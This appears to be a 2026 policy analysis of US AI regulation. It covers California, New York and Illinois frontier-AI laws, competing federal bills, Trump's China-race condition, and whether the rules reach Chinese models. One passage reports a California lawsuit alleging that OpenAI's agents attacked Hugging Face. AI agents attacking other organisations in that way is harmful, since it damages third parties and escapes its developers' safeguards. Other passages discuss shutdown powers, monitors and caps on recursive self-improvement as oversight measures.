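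There may also not be enough auditors. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the skills to staff a demanding audit system, and that training more could take longer than many lawmakers realise. A shortage would matter for the race with China as well as for safety, because if a law made companies wait for an audit before each release, a two-week check could become a queue of several months.

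### State laws already in force or on their way

The states have gone further than Washington. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased models from theft. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the state can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

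New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, requires them to publish a safety plan, and gives them only 72 hours to report a serious incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

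Opponents of state AI laws usually object that fifty states could each make different demands. So far the differences are small for frontier developers. A company that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours can send much the same report to California days before its deadline there. California's law, SB 53, hasn't visibly slowed anyone either, since METR found Anthropic's research moving at double speed ten months after the law took effect. This is reassuring about disclosure rules but is little evidence about stricter ones, because SB 53 doesn't let the state block a model's release.

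Trump tried to block state AI laws in December 2025. His order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. It also threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money and asked for a draft federal law to override the state laws. A later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the aim as protecting innovation from an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime".

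But an executive order can't repeal a state law. Only Congress or a court can override one. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. In the year since Trump's order, California's law has come into force, New York has prepared to enforce its own and Illinois has passed a stricter one. In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress to override state laws that burden AI developers and advising it not to create a new AI regulator. Congress has not overridden them, and three of the bills its members have since proposed would create a regulator.

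States can also use ordinary law. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that its agents' attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A month earlier, eight state attorneys general had sued the company over claims that ChatGPT harms children (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026). Lawsuits fit Trump's condition because they don't delay releases. They make companies more careful, but nobody knows how careful they need to be until a court decides what a developer should have foreseen, which can take years.

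California may soon ask for much more. On 18 November it published a report, commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, that recommends independent monitors inside AI companies, and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to "cap" recursive self-improvement. One way to set a cap would be to limit the share of a company's computing power that it can use for research. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) presents California as the best chance for fast action, and reports that the next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to start work on the recommendations with the legislature in January.

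A state cap fits Trump's condition worst of all the American proposals. Most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California, so a strict cap there would slow much of the American industry without slowing China's. Trump couldn't veto the cap, so to block it he would have to win in court or persuade a Democratic Congress to override Democratic-led California.

### The bills in Congress

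The federal debate began this summer with a proposed bargain. Companies would accept some national safety rules, and Congress would stop the states from making their own. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

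Critics objected to the bill's preemption of state law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought preemption made it harmful on balance (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". A ceiling stops states from demanding more than the federal law does, which a floor would allow.

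Obernolte and Trahan conceded some of this. In July they introduced the safety part as the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption, and the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, endorsed it, according to Capitol Releases. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill would license competing outside organisations to check developers' work and let the government revoke the licence of any that did the job badly, according to Fathom, a group that supports independent checks.

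On 19 November, after the election, Trahan published a revised version of the July bill that sets a floor and adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. The revision would therefore require more of the companies than the July bill did. Obernolte, the July bill's Republican co-author, is still discussing the new version with her but has not formally signed on.

Two rivals have joined it since. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who does the testing and how much the regulator can demand:

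- **The FRONTIER Act** relies on outside checkers and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, also uses outside checkers but requires approval before a developer can release an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models before the company used them internally as well as before it released them.

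The SAFE AI Act is also the only one that deals directly with the speed of development. The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing a model, and could require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has announced it will voluntarily allow some form of embedded evaluators, so embedding them is less radical than it sounds.

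Trump could sign the SAFE AI Act and never use its power to limit the pace of development, although at first sight it is the bill he is most likely to reject. The act would allow the regulator to set such limits but not require it to, and the regulator would sit in a department whose secretary answers to him. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so if he signed it after 20 July 2027, they would start after his term ends in January 2029. The emergency power to halt a model would begin almost at once, but that too would belong to his commerce secretary.

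The same features should worry the bill's supporters. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano now puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, according to Hashim and colleagues. If it did arrive that soon, a law that took effect 18 months after his estimate would be too late. The MONITOR Act gives Trump less discretion, because a developer would need approval whether or not his officials were worried. How much the Act slowed developers would depend on how quickly officials responded.

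On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the draft would also override some state laws, and that Anthropic had called this wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. According to Mowshowitz, Dario Amodei has since published an essay on five things he says AI legislation needs to include, and has described steps that Anthropic has taken towards them on its own.

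Republican leaders have offered less legislative text. Senate Republican leader John Thune has reportedly been working on a bill with Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar, but in October Hashim and Irwin thought the two were far from a deal. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supports a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue". A kill switch is easy to support if nobody expects to use it, but Guthrie's position still goes further than Trump has gone in public.

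### The same questions for each rule

| Rule | Does it delay development? | Does it bind Chinese models sold in the US? | Does it protect the lead? | Does it override state law? | Have Trump or his staff commented? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | No, but may delay release by up to 30 days | No, it is voluntary | Yes, through cyber defence | No | Trump signed it |
| September accord, with December deadlines | Hardly | No, all six signatories are American | Not directly | No | Trump signed it, and officials agreed the dates |
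| California, New York and Illinois laws | Hardly | On paper, if the developer is large enough | Slightly, through security plans | They are state laws | The 2025 order opposes burdensome state laws |
| California's November proposals | Yes, if the state used a cap or shutdown | Not settled | No | They would be state laws | None known |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Only if the government blocks a model | Probably, above a computing threshold | Not directly | Not stronger laws | None known |
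| MONITOR Act | Not directly, but release needs approval | Depends on final wording | Slightly, by delaying copying | Not stronger laws | None known |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes, if the regulator limits the pace | Depends on final wording | Not directly | Not stronger laws | None known |
| Anthropic's October draft | Only if a court agrees to block a model | Depends on final wording | Not directly | Some of it | None known |

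None of these rules requires a developer to stop work as soon as it takes effect. The strictest ones give officials the power to slow or stop a company, so whether they meet Trump's condition depends largely on who holds that power. His administration would hold it until January 2029 under the federal bills, and a Democratic governor would hold it under California's proposals.

### Can American rules reach Chinese models?

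A law that bound only American developers would give their Chinese competitors an advantage in the American market as well as in China. Congress can avoid some of that advantage by covering any developer that sells to Americans. The July version of the FRONTIER Act applied to any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). At least as written, that includes Moonshot and DeepSeek if they do business in the United States.

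The threshold may let them out again. A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed to train a model at six operations for each active parameter and each token (roughly, a word or part of a word) of training text. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, its model of December 2024, gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

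That is about a thirtieth of the threshold, yet the model alarmed Washington a few weeks later. Newer Chinese models have probably used much more computing power, but export controls still push Chinese companies to get more out of less, and a rule based on computing power exempts those that succeed. The June order avoids this problem because it defines a covered model by what it can do. American officials could test what any open-weight model can do without the developer's help.

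Enforcement against Chinese companies is harder. The government could forbid American cloud companies from running an untested Chinese model for their customers, and could fine a Chinese company that has assets in the country. But it can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so a rule that kept an American model off the market would only make a Chinese one less convenient to use. This unfairness mostly affects rules that stop a release. American companies would lose few customers by having to report accidents, even if every Chinese company ignored the requirement.

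Testing could also harm the US lead by making it easier for spies to steal information about models. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would make those systems a target. If the government inspects every frontier developer, it needs to protect what it learns at least as well as the developers do.

### How each side uses China

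Opponents of regulation often treat any obstacle to AI as help for Beijing. In September Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and added that only China was happy about it (quoted in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). At the time, he was lumping together people who wanted safety tests and people who didn't want a data centre next door.

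Supporters of the milder bills accept Trump's condition and claim that their own bill meets it. Obernolte said that the July FRONTIER Act would "ensure the United States remains the global leader in AI", in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In an essay for Transformer, Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran argued that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. That argument is close to what Trump told Douthat, and it lets Republicans vote for a bill without admitting that they have changed their minds.

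Public opinion gives some reason to look for a rule that meets Trump's condition. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reported in June.

Democrats do not agree on how much the race with China should matter. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) describes several camps and quotes a party insider who told Irwin, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark." Progressives around Senator Bernie Sanders favour moratoriums and protection for workers. More business-friendly members would pace advanced AI rather than ban it, and would make data centre companies share the benefits with local people rather than keep the companies out. Others want to start with widely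 accepted measures, such as making California's and New York's disclosure rules national.

Trump's condition divides these camps, which may be useful to him. He could sign a national disclosure law that would barely reduce the US lead over China, and that would give the incremental Democrats a success. A moratorium on development would not meet his condition unless China joined it. If he offered the incremental Democrats a quick deal, the other camps would have to choose between a weak law and no law.

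Another group of Democrats wants independent audits of frontier models and tighter limits on chip exports. Their proposal addresses the China argument, because slowing China's developers would give the United States more room to regulate its own. Republicans may be receptive. When Jensen Huang testified to Congress in early December about Nvidia chips reaching China, members of both parties attacked him, and Republican Brian Mast accused him of "very willful blindness". It would be awkward for Trump to veto a bill pairing audits with chip controls on the ground that it helped Beijing, but more awkward to sign it if he wanted something from Xi at the time.

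### Could the condition rule out any bill?

Trump's response to an entirely voluntary order suggests that his objection was at least partly about delay, so some rules might meet his condition. He turned the order down in May, citing the US lead over China. That supports the cynical view that his condition is a polite refusal. If he thinks a voluntary order can threaten the lead, he can always find some way in which a law might help China. But twelve days later he signed a shorter version, with a number he could accept.

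Congress could use that 30-day limit in a testing law, letting developers release a model if officials hadn't answered by the deadline. This would limit the delay whatever the regulator's workload, though it would also reward a government for hiring too few testers. Trump would find it hard to explain why a 30-day wait that was safe as a voluntary measure became dangerous once it applied to everyone.

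Congress could also write Trump's condition into the law. Many American laws on foreign policy let the president suspend a requirement if he certifies that the national interest demands it. An AI law could let the president suspend a limit on development if he certified, with published evidence, that it had put the United States well behind China. Trump would then have to explain how he compared the two countries' progress and what he meant by "deep", and future presidents would have to meet the same test.

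The danger is that Trump would sign the waiver on the first day and again every time it came up for renewal. In 1995 Congress ordered the US embassy in Israel to move to Jerusalem, but let the president waive the requirement for six months at a time if national security required it. Presidents of both parties, including Trump at first, used waivers to delay the move for nearly twenty years.
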